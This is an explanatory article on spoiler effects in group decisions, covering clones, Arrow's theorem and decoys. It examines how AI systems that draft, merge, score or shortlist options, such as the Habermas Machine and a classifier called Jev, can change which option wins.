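# Spoiler effects when AI systems summarize or rank options for group decisions

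## What a spoiler is and where an AI assistant can create one

In voting theory, a spoiler is a losing option whose presence changes which other option wins. The familiar case is a minor candidate who takes votes from a similar major candidate, letting an opponent of both win. Spoilers can also occur when a group votes on proposals or written statements. Groups have begun to use AI systems to write, merge, score and shortlist these options, which affects which ones compete and can therefore create or remove a spoiler.

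For example, 100 residents of a town might vote on how to use a plot of land. If the options are a park and a housing scheme, and 55 residents prefer the park while 45 prefer housing, the park wins. But if an AI assistant draws up the list from residents' comments and enters the park proposal twice in different wordings, the park's supporters could split 28 to 27 between the two entries. Housing would then win with 45 votes, even though no one's preference between the park and housing had changed.

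An option is anything the group could choose, so the town now has three: park A, park B and housing. A ballot is one resident's vote, usually a ranking of the options from best to worst. The first choices above leave open how housing supporters rank the two park wordings. If they all put A above B, the full ballots look like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
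| 28 | Park A | Park B | Housing |
| 27 | Park B | Park A | Housing |
| 45 | Housing | Park A | Park B |

The town used plurality voting, which counts only first choices and picks the option with the most, even if that is less than a majority. A head-to-head majority vote compares two options by counting how many ballots rank each above the other, ignoring the rest of the list. Park A beats housing 55 to 45 and beats park B 73 to 27, so it is the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other option head-to-head. Plurality voting picked housing, which loses head-to-head to both parks.

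Park B is a spoiler because removing it from every ballot changes the winner. The 27 residents who had it first now have park A first, and park A wins 55 to 45. (Removing park A instead makes park B win, so each wording spoils the vote for the other.) *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) gives this removal test as one of the more common definitions of a spoiler and applies it to the Alaska election, which Mary Peltola won. If Sarah Palin, who lost, is removed from the ballots, Nick Begich wins because he beats Peltola head-to-head. Alaska used a ranked-choice rule, so the problem is not limited to plurality voting.

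The two park wordings are also clones, meaning options that every voter ranks next to each other. The term comes from the economist Nicolaus Tideman, whose paper *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) begins with a school election. At 12, Tideman was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Michelle's and Charlotte's supporters all ranked the other girl second, the two were clones, and Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

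Tideman's definition refers only to ballots. Two options are clones if no voter ranks anything between them, even if their texts have hardly a word in common. Options whose texts are nearly identical may not be clones, for example because one drops a playground that some families care about more than anything else on the list. Software that compares wording can therefore suggest which options are clones but can't establish it.

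Many real spoilers don't meet the strict definition. In Florida's 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Al Gore, while Ralph Nader received 97,488 votes. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, think it reasonable to assume that, without Nader in the race, enough of his voters would have chosen Gore to give him the state. But some voters must have ranked Bush between Gore and Nader, so Gore and Nader were at most approximate clones, meaning options that most but not all voters rank next to one another.

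A spoiler need not resemble the option it harms. Holliday and Pacuit borrow a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used a rule that drops the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. Of every 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first and the Democrat second, 29 rank the Democrat first and the Progressive second, and 34 rank the Progressive first and the Democrat second. The Democrat would beat the Progressive 66 to 34 and the Republican 63 to 37 head-to-head, but has the fewest first choices and drops out, so the Progressive wins. The Republican is a spoiler because the Democrat would win if the Republican were not running. An assistant that merged every near-duplicate on the list would not remove this spoiler.

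### Arrow's theorem and the two meanings of independence

The question of whether any counting rule can avoid spoilers usually leads to a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow looked for a rule that combines people's rankings of some options into one group ranking, subject to conditions that look mild. The rule must accept any rankings people might submit and return a proper ranking, possibly with ties. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree. No single person's preferences may always prevail. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how people order those two, which is Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are more than two options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

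Deciding each pair of options by majority satisfies IIA, because each result depends only on how voters rank that pair, but it can fail to produce a group ranking. Suppose three voters rank three options XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. These results form a cycle, so there is no group ranking.

Arrow's IIA is slightly different from a ban on spoilers, though people often read it as one. In Arrow's setting, the options are fixed and the ballots vary. Suppose park A, park B and housing all stay on the list, but the 27 residents who ranked park B first move park A above it. Every resident still has the same view of park A against housing. Under plurality voting, however, housing led park A by 45 to 28 before the change, and park A leads housing by 55 to 45 after it. This violates Arrow's IIA even though no option was added or removed.

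When people talk about spoilers, they normally mean that removing a losing option should not change the winner. This condition keeps voters' preferences fixed and varies the list of options. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) points out that a framework that fixes the candidates in advance cannot express conditions about adding or removing them, and gives Tideman's clone condition as one example.

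Arrow contributed to the confusion. To motivate IIA, he described a candidate who dies after polling and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters had ranked the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this example seems not to illustrate IIA, because an option disappears while everyone's preferences presumably stay the same. Scholars disagree about whether Arrow confused two conditions, but merging them is still common. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), for instance, presents Arrow's theorem as a result about removing a losing candidate, though it also cites a separate 2001 theorem about candidates who choose whether to run.

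A procedure can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. For example, a clerk might count first choices once, on the full ballots, and then strike losing options off the result sheet without transferring their votes. Striking a loser never changes the winner, because the totals stay the same. Arrow's IIA still fails, because the order of park A and housing depends on where 27 residents rank park B. A useful deletion test therefore has to remove the option from every ballot, move up the options below it, and count again.

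Any rule that names one winner and follows the majority when only two options remain can produce a spoiler when an option is deleted. The three voters in the cycle show this without Arrow's theorem. If the rule picks X, deleting Y makes Z the winner, because two of the three voters prefer Z to X, so Y was a spoiler. The same reasoning works if the rule picks Y or Z.

Cycles are also the only case where spoilers are unavoidable. Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* explains why. If a Condorcet winner exists and the rule always elects it, deleting other options cannot unseat it, since it still beats everything that remains. The town had a Condorcet winner, so a different counting rule would have avoided its spoiler, which came from combining a duplicated option with plurality voting. Arrow's proof establishes that every rule fails for some set of ballots, but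 it doesn't estimate how often.

Holliday and Pacuit dispute that every change of winner under deletion is a fault. Suppose X beats Y by a single vote, Z beats X by a wider margin, and Y beats Z by a wider margin still. They would elect Y, whose only defeat is the narrowest. Without Z, X would have won, so Z passes the removal test for a spoiler. But a majority prefers Z to X, and they see nothing wrong with Z's presence counting against X. They would prevent only cases where the spoiler loses head-to-head to the option it harms. On the town's ballots, park B is a spoiler for park A in this narrower sense (73 residents prefer A), but park A is not one for park B.

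Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's IIA is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people hold their preferences. So a counting rule that violates IIA is not necessarily bad. The removal test seems the better first check on a process that involves an AI system, because it needs only the winner with the option and the winner without it. If the winner changes, people can then debate whether the change was justified.

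### Four routes from an added option to a different winner

AI systems already work at several of the points where an option can enter or leave a group decision. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two well-known examples. The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that writes consensus statements for a group, and Pol.is uses voting and clustering to map where participants disagree. In such a process, an added option that does not win can change the result in four ways. It can change how the same preferences add up, what voters prefer, the scores a model gives to the other options, or which options reach the ballot.

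The town's vote went wrong because the count split the park's support between the park and its duplicate, while residents' views of the park and the housing scheme stayed the same. A recount test, in which an option is deleted from the existing ballots and the votes are counted again, reliably detects this kind of spoiler, but only if the ballots are rankings. If each resident had marked only one option, deleting park B would have left 27 ballots blank, with no way to tell which remaining option those voters preferred. Tideman made the same point about plurality elections in general, where one usually cannot know whether candidates are clones without voters' full rankings.

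AI systems that write options can easily produce duplicates. In the simulated legislature of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a mediator model reads the positions of agents that stand in for lawmakers and writes a slate of candidate statements. It writes every statement on a slate from the same input, so the statements differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, and some will probably be close to clones. A mediator of this kind can therefore add a near-duplicate by accident, whereas Tideman nominated Charlotte on purpose.

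An added option can also change what people want. Suppose the assistant lists the park, the housing scheme, and a second housing scheme that costs more and has fewer flats. Nobody ranks the expensive scheme first, but it makes the original scheme look like good value. Six residents who would have ranked the park first now rank the original scheme first, and it wins 51 to 49. The expensive scheme is a decoy, an option that few people choose but that makes a similar, better one more attractive. Researchers have long known that people's choices shift in this way. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) lists near-duplicates, merely similar options and inferior decoys among the additions that change how people divide between two other options.

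A recount cannot detect this change. Deleting the expensive scheme from the 100 ballots still leaves the result at 51 to 49, because the residents had already seen the scheme when they ranked the options. Detecting the change requires a rerun test, which repeats the step with a different list and, in this case, with new participants who never saw the decoy. A different result would not prove that anyone made a mistake, since a third option sometimes gives voters information they are right to use.

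A similar effect can occur inside the AI system before anyone votes. Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They used classification tasks, such as sorting customers' messages to a bank by what the customer wanted. For each text, the researchers kept the correct label and its strongest wrong rival, added a third label, and checked whether the odds between the first two changed. Every kind of label they added changed the odds. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which itself received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted them by more than the model's run-to-run variation. In the two main datasets, the typical shift multiplied or divided the odds by between 1.2 and 1.7, and paraphrases of the wrong answer caused the largest shifts. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open model and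 found that adding a label changed the odds there too.

(Independence in these experiments means a condition on the odds within a single chooser's decision, due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and not Arrow's condition on a group ranking.)

Neither experiment involved a group decision, and a shift in odds matters only when the race is close enough for it to change the order. But a town that has a model score its proposals and immediately builds the top one relies on this kind of number. If adding park B to the prompt lowers park A's score relative to housing, park B can be a spoiler before any resident votes. Deleting park B's line from the saved scores will not remove the effect, because the other scores come from a call that included it. The town would have to call the model again with the shorter list, and do so more than once. Two identical calls to Jev typically give different answers,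 so Rajput and colleagues ran every option set twice and subtracted the noise.

Simulated elections, in which a model predicts how each participant would rank the options, have the same weakness. Recounting the predicted ballots shows whether the counting rule caused the spoiler effect, but it misses any effect the extra option had on the predictions.

The last way an assistant can create a spoiler is by choosing the shortlist. Suppose it scores each proposal independently of the others and sends the top two to a vote. Housing scores 90 and the park 80, so both go through, and the park wins 55 to 45. Now someone submits a reworded housing proposal that scores 85. The shortlist becomes two versions of housing, so one of them wins and the group never votes on the park. If the original wording wins, the reworded one has changed the outcome without winning or changing anyone's opinion. *The Spoiler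 Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) defines a spoiler in elections with several seats as a losing candidate whose removal changes the set of winners. A shortlist is such a set of winners, but the reworded housing proposal was on it and so was not a loser at that stage. One has to follow the process through to the final vote to see that it was a spoiler.

Recounting the final ballots doesn't help here because the park is not on them. Anyone who kept the long list and its scores can reapply the cutoff without the reworded proposal and see the park return to the shortlist. This requires no new model calls if the scores are independent of one another. To learn whether the park would then have won, the town needs votes that include it.

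A single duplicate can act as a spoiler in several of these ways at once. Park B might split the vote, shift the model's scores for park A, and push a library off the shortlist. A clean recount rules out the vote split but not the other two effects.

### Influence that is not a spoiler effect

An AI system can distort a group's decision without creating a spoiler. Suppose the assistant always describes housing warmly and the park flatly, whatever else is on the list. This bias may well change the winner from the park to housing, but it is not a spoiler effect, because removing another losing option would not make the park win. Correcting the descriptions would fix it.

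Much the same goes for the choice of counting rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) uses tasks in which two established procedures for combining people's preferences lead to different recommendations, and examines what happens when a language model may choose between them. This choice gives the model considerable power over the outcome, even though the list of options stays the same. The way a system groups options can also affect the result. The economist Charles Plott studied procedures that divide the options into smaller sets, choose from each set, and then choose among the survivors. With the three-way cycle from earlier, starting with the sets {X, Y} and {Y, Z} leads to X, while starting with {X, Z} and {Y, Z} leads to Y. An assistant that reads proposals in batches could produce the same effect without adding or dropping any. This would be agenda control, which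 is influence gained by deciding what people vote on or in what order. Nominating Charlotte was also agenda control, and it worked by introducing a spoiler.

Omissions need more care, because an option can be left out through a plain error or because of a spoiler. If the assistant leaves the park off the list because it misread a comment, that is an error. If it leaves the park off because a second housing proposal took the last place, and the first housing proposal then wins, the second is a spoiler. The same can happen in a summary. An assistant with a 300-word limit might cover two options fully, then make room for a third by cutting the sentence that says the park would prevent flooding. If the park loses the vote because of that cut, and the third option also loses, the third option is a spoiler, even if no resident considered it.

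## Collecting, writing and merging the options

An AI system can put near-duplicates on a list by passing on similar proposals that people submitted, or by writing several versions of one proposal itself. The duplicates can split the vote, as the second park entry did in the town. Merging them prevents the split, but if the system merges options that voters regard as different, the merged option can win a vote that each of the originals would have lost.

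### Duplicates in what people submit

US federal agencies receive many near-duplicate comments. Before an agency finalizes a regulation, it usually publishes a draft and invites comments, and campaign groups often give their supporters a template to send in. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and searched an earlier batch of 10.8 million for near-identical texts. In that batch, 73% of comments matched no other, but 424 groups of at least a thousand near-identical comments together made up 20%. The largest group, about 98,000 comments, came from a 2017 review of national monuments. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a smaller collection of 1,260 comments, of which 475 were near-duplicates of nine campaign templates.

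The agency makes the decision, so these comments are not options on a ballot. But an assistant that turned every comment into an option would list one campaign's proposal thousands of times. Keeping a single copy of each text, as Spangher and colleagues did for their analysis, discards the number of people who sent it. That number matters to an agency trying to gauge support from the comments, but much less to a town about to vote, because the ballots will show how many people support each option.

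### Duplicates that a model writes

Language models tend to repeat themselves when a request has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated texts close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Drawing options from several models therefore would not guarantee variety.

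These scores exaggerate the repetition, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original paper compared them only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. A revised version of that paper describes this comparison as just a reference for the scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will score much higher even if their ideas differ. Using the original team's data, Schaeffer and colleagues picked out pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

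Some repetition remains after this correction. Pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did. It's unclear whether people would do better, because neither paper includes a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. About 80% of the answers compared it to a river, sometimes along with other things, and dozens of other comparisons appeared less often. If a model wrote town proposals in the same pattern, roughly eight in ten would contain the same idea. That is probably close to a worst case, since time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

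Asking for variety helps somewhat. When the researchers told models to avoid clichés or to avoid the answer most models would give, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had a clear main idea, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. A town that asks a model for unusual proposals should still check the results for duplicates.

A model working without residents' input may also miss what they care about. When Spangher and colleagues had models comment on proposed regulations, only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that people had made. The models' comments were broad and lacked the specific evidence and personal experience in people's comments. This is a reason to have a model start from people's opinions, as the Habermas Machine does.

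### How the Habermas Machine writes and selects statements

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find a statement they can all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on adults in the UK, mostly in groups of five. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure ran as follows:

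1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. The system held a simulated election among the sixteen candidates, using a smaller model to predict each participant's ranking, and kept the winner.
4. The system repeated steps 2 and 3 to produce several finalists, and the participants ranked these themselves. The same counting rule picked the winner.
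5. Each participant privately wrote a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, again selecting finalists through simulated elections. The participants ranked the new finalists, and then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

All this took about 15 minutes per question.

A total of 5,734 people took part in the experiments. The best-known result comes from 439 of them, in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as a human mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Neither statement went through a critique round. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements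 were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

Groups also moved closer to agreement. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of the question rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement also increased in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. It did not increase in a separate experiment where participants only read and rated each other's opinions. By the researchers' measure, the first-round statements reflected minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave those opinions more than proportional weight.

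These results show that people liked the statements and that the process brought them closer together. They don't show whether a losing statement ever changed which one won, because the experiments did not repeat the process with a different set of candidates.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated vote splitting. Sixteen statements based on the same five opinions are likely to overlap, so they chose a counting rule, the Schulze method, that is independent of clones. Under such a rule, adding or removing a clone can change which of the clones wins, but not whether one of them wins. In Tideman's school election, for example, the Schulze method would have elected Michelle or Charlotte.

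They did much less to make the candidates different from one another. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the system had no special mechanism for producing a varied set and only prevented the same candidate from appearing more than once. Two statements that differed by a single word could therefore both be included. They also recognize that participants might feel poorly represented by the available statements even if the votes are counted fairly.

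A clone-independent rule can't solve that problem. If all sixteen candidates express the same compromise, the rule will pick one of them, and participants never get to vote on a different compromise that half of them would have preferred. Repeating the simulated election to get more finalists might not help much, since each run draws on the same opinions and selects for the same predicted preferences. Delemazure (2026) notes in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that the statements participants ranked are often very similar. More than a third of the rounds contained at least one pair of exact clones, partly because the groups were so small.

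The guarantee also applies only to exact clones in the rankings that the system counts. In the simulated election, a model predicts these rankings and can get them wrong. If it predicts that even one participant would rank a third statement between two near-identical ones, the two are only approximate clones, and the guarantee does not cover them.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticizes the design for limiting people to writing and evaluating opinions. This means participants can't put their own statements on the ballot. If the model leaves out a point, they can only raise it in a critique and hope that the revision includes it.

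### Comparing the texts

The town could avoid relying on the counting rule by merging duplicates before the vote. The easiest way to find them is to compare their wording. *When Models Disagree* grouped comments whose first 500 characters matched once capitalization and punctuation were removed. This catches exact copies of a campaign letter but misses a copy with a new greeting at the top. It also discards a comment that opens with the campaign's text and ends with the sender's own proposal.

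Spangher and colleagues used a more flexible method called MinHash. It breaks two texts into short overlapping pieces and estimates the fraction of all distinct pieces that appear in both. Small edits, such as a changed greeting, barely affect the score.

This method is weak because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a proposal has 100 words and the runs are three words long, which gives 98 runs. Replacing ten well-spaced words with synonyms changes 30 of them. The two versions then share 68 of 128 different runs and score 0.53, although they mean the same thing. Inserting "not" once into the original breaks two runs and creates three new ones. Those versions share 96 of 101 different runs and score 0.95, although one may now propose the opposite of the other. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that modern campaigns often use software to vary the wording of each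 submission, and that MinHash then treats the results as separate texts.

Embeddings are better at recognizing synonyms, but they don't reliably distinguish proposals with the same idea from proposals that only share a subject. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed, a fifth to a third of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. If the same is true of town proposals, merging every pair above 0.8 would combine many that differ in substance. The town could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more real duplicates.

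A language model could instead read each pair of proposals and judge whether they express the same idea. This is probably the best of the text-based methods, since the model can recognize that adding "not" changes a proposal's meaning and that substituting a synonym doesn't. But it still compares only the texts and doesn't predict how residents will rank the proposals.

### When a merged option wins and its versions would lose

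Suppose residents submit two proposals for a park. Version 1 has a playground and bans dogs, while version 2 is a dog park with no playground. The 100 residents would rank them and the housing scheme like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Park version 1 | Housing | Park version 2 |
| 30 | Park version 2 | Housing | Park version 1 |
| 40 | Housing | Either version | The other version |

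An assistant merges the two versions into one option called "park". If each park supporter assumes that this means the version they like, the park beats housing 60 to 40. But the town would have to build a specific version. Housing beats version 1 by 70 to 30, because the 30 people who want the dog park would rather have housing than a playground and a ban on dogs. Housing also beats version 2 by 70 to 30. Housing is therefore the Condorcet winner, and it lost only because the assistant merged the two versions.

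Merging would have been harmless with the town's original ballots. On those ballots, every resident who preferred park A to housing also preferred park B to housing, so either park would win 55 to 45, and so would a merged one. The assistant can't tell from the number of park supporters whether merging is harmless. The park has more first-choice support in the case where merging goes wrong.

Keeping the versions separate would have worked here even under plurality voting, because housing would have won with 40 votes to 30 for each park. In the first example, keeping them separate under plurality voting made the wrong option win, so a town that uses this method can't have a fixed rule for whether to merge similar proposals. It has to know whether the supporters of one version would accept the other.

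A recount of the merged ballots would not reveal the mistake, because those ballots don't record what anyone thinks of the two versions. The town could avoid the mistake by holding a final vote between housing and the specific park it would build. Housing would win that vote 70 to 30.

The town could also keep both versions on the ballot and count the votes with a clone-independent rule. Exact clones won't split the vote, and residents who see the versions as different can show that on their ballots. Under such a rule, failing to merge two options is usually a smaller mistake than merging them wrongly. The main drawbacks are that residents have more to read and that the rule's guarantee doesn't cover approximate clones.

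A model might instead write a compromise, such as a park with a playground and a fenced area for dogs. That is a new option, and the town can't tell from the rankings of the two originals how much support it would have. Parents might still object to the dogs, and dog owners might find the fenced area too small. The town would have to put the compromise to a vote like any other option, just as the Habermas Machine has participants rank the statements it writes.

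### Comparing how voters rank the options

Clones are defined by how people vote, so rankings are a more direct guide to merging than the options' texts. To measure how close two options are to being clones, Delemazure uses the proportion of voters who do not rank them next to each other and the average number of options that voters place between them. Both measures are zero for exact clones.

The two measures can give conflicting results when there are many options. In one of Delemazure's examples, ten voters rank 100 options. Nine of them rank one pair side by side, but the tenth puts the other 98 options between them. The first measure is 0.1, which suggests near-clones, while the second is 9.8. A town that looked only at the first would miss how strongly one voter distinguishes the two options.

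In the example with the playground and the dog park, 60 of the 100 residents rank housing between the two parks, so both measures equal 0.6. Delemazure proves that the first measure, averaged over all pairs in an election with *m* options, is always (*m* − 2)/*m*. With three options this is one third, so the two parks are further from being clones than the average pair. If half of housing's supporters rank each park second, each park scores 0.2 with housing. By this measure, each park is closer to being a clone of housing than of the other park, which comparing the texts would not have suggested.

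Larger groups of similar options are harder to find than pairs. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends on what counts as a group. If the town wants every set of options that at least 80 residents rank consecutively, a program can find them quickly by taking each run of neighboring options on each ballot and counting how many other residents also keep those options together. But finding a set of a given size that every resident ranks close together, with a few other options allowed in between, is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. It becomes manageable if only very few other options may come in between. Dividing a whole list into groups of at most three is NP-complete under either definition. This difficulty should not matter for a town with a dozen options, but it could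 for a consultation with thousands.

A more practical problem is that people can't rank the options until they have seen a list. The town would need to hold a trial vote, perhaps with a sample of residents, or have a model predict the rankings. A trial vote takes time, and predictions bring back the risk that the model overlooks a difference residents care about.

Even exact clones may be worth keeping separate. If every resident ranks a library and a swimming pool next to each other, in either order, merging them would not affect how either compares with housing. But if the merged option won, the town would still have to decide which one to build, and the merged ballots would not show which one residents preferred.

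### Asking the people who proposed them

The town could also ask the people who submitted similar proposals whether they would accept a merged version, since they know why they wrote them. The person who proposed the playground would probably point out that a dog park is no substitute. Software could flag similar pairs so that the town only had to contact a few people, and it could keep both proposals if either proposer objected.

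The Habermas Machine's critique round is similar in some ways, but everyone in the group takes part, and they critique a single statement rather than judge whether two statements belong together. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised winner to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because they had put more effort into it. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 245 people, in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher. So people's objections to a draft can contain information that the model did not get from their original opinions, and proposers' objections to a merger might too.

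But proposers may not answer honestly. Tideman gained from the split vote, so he had good reason to say that Michelle and Charlotte were quite different candidates. Even honest proposers speak only for themselves, and both might be happy with a merged park that many of their neighbors would rank below housing.

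## Having a model score or rank the options

Once the town has a list, it could ask a model to score or rank the proposals. A losing proposal can act as a spoiler at this step if how the model rates one proposal depends on which others are on the list.

### Luce's rule and the two buses

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choice under which an added option can't disturb the rest. Each option *i* has a fixed strength *v*, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength on the list:

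P(i) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

The probabilities of any two options on the same list have the same denominator, so dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels it and leaves v(A)/v(B), which doesn't depend on the other options. Adding a new option lowers both probabilities but doesn't change the odds between them.

The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that Luce's rule goes wrong when one option is a copy of another. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, so each option has strength 1. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under Luce's rule, all three options now have probability 1/3, so the chance of driving drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Most people would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

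Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, gives that more sensible answer. The chooser picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one remains. The two buses share every feature that separates them from the car, so they split the red bus's old share and the car keeps its half. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1, whereas under Luce's rule adding a second bus cannot change them.

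Elimination by aspects gives the sensible answer, but it can change the winner if the town simply picks the option with the highest number. Suppose a model gives the park 55% and housing 45%, and someone adds a second wording of the park option. Under Luce's rule, each park option gets 35.5% and housing gets 29%, so a park option still ranks first. Under elimination by aspects, each park option gets 27.5% and housing wins with 45%, as it did in the town's plurality vote. Luce's rule has its own problem if the town reads the numbers as levels of support, because entering the park twice raises its total from 55% to 71%.

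### Adding options to Jev's list

Rajput and colleagues designed their October 2026 test of Jev partly to see which of these two accounts fits it. They registered their hypotheses and froze the materials and analysis code before the first measured call, then made 299,463 calls, most of them in a main run that cost $6.79. They used 1,000 texts from each of two collections of customer requests, plus 500 news stories as a control. They measured shifts in the odds only on the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, where the correct label and its strongest wrong rival had each received at least 5% of the probability, so those results apply to texts where the choice was fairly close.

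They measured each shift in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. A shift of 0.2 nats turns a 50–50 split into 55–45, and a shift of 0.52 nats turns it into 63–37.

The researchers squared each shift and subtracted the part due to run-to-run noise, which they estimated from the squared differences between repeated runs. On artificial data with no real effect, the corrected figure averaged zero, while a simpler subtraction wrongly gave a positive shift.

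| Added label | Typical shift in the two main collections (nats) | Bank messages whose top label changed |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same collection | 0.20–0.21 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong rival | 0.24–0.32 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong rival | 0.43–0.52 | 14.7% |

For comparison, the run-to-run noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and the top label changed between identical calls about 1% of the time. The last column includes cases where the added label ranked first, which would not be spoilers.

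The paraphrase result falls between the two accounts. The correct label had 65.6% of the probability on average before the researchers added the paraphrase and 64.0% afterwards, where Luce's rule predicts about 49%. So the paraphrase took its share almost entirely from the label it copied, as elimination by aspects predicts, but it got only about a third of their combined share, not half. If Jev treated the town's proposals the same way, and started with the park on 55% and housing on 45%, a second park wording would leave the original on about 37%, the copy on 19% and housing on 44%, putting housing first.

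The shifts also grew as the list got longer, with no sign of leveling off. When the researchers padded the list with unrelated labels, the typical shift was 0.26 nats with four labels, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1 nat can move a probability of 70% to 46% or 86%. Accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 81.4% over the same range, so Jev still usually picked the right label even though its scores changed considerably. A town could be fairly safe using such a model to pick a clear favorite, but it could be badly misled if it compared a score from a list of ten proposals with a score from a list of forty.

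The researchers also tried asking a separate yes/no question about each label as a remedy. This worked, and no added label shifted the ratio between two scores by more than 0.02 nats. One call can cover the whole list, because questions in the same call don't affect one another. But the label with the highest yes score was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label Jev chose from a list. With 128 labels, the gap was 15.6 points (69.3% against 84.9%). Kev-4B, an open model built to score each option on its own, had a similar weakness. On the close cases, it was slightly more accurate than Jev with two labels but less accurate with 255.

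These results come from text classification, where the labels are short and each text has a correct answer, so applying them to a group's proposals is an inference. The dependence on the list seems likely to carry over to other models that read all the options together. In the same study, an ordinary language model that had all the labels in its prompt was less stable than Jev, with typical shifts of 0.70 to 1.10 nats. The loss of accuracy is harder to apply to group decisions, since there is no correct label for what a town should do with a plot of land.

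### One at a time, in pairs or as a whole list

Developers of search and recommendation systems have long faced the same choice of method. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) compares the number of calls each method needs and how sensitive it is to the order of the inputs. For a town with 12 proposals, the trade-offs look like this:

| Method | Calls | Sensitivity to order | How another option can interfere |
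|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 12 | Low | Only when the town compares the scores |
| In pairs | 66 | Medium | When the town combines the results |
| Whole list | 1 | High | In every score |

The sources disagree about which method gives the best judgments. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* reports that whole-list ranking is the most accurate. *SCAN* (2025) assumes that comparing pairs works better than scoring answers one at a time, because a model that sees two answers together can find the differences between them. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when weaker answers contained superficial features that the judging model favored, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scores.

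These findings are compatible because a side-by-side comparison makes differences more visible, including ones that shouldn't count. If two proposals are close in substance but one has a confident tone and a list of benefits, a model comparing the two could easily prefer that one because of how it is written.

*SCAN* combines the two methods. The model first compares some answers to work out which criteria matter and how much, then scores each answer separately against them. This would work well for a town that fixed the criteria before scoring. If the town worked them out again whenever a proposal arrived, a car park proposal with no chance of winning could add "parking" to the criteria and change the order of the park and housing.

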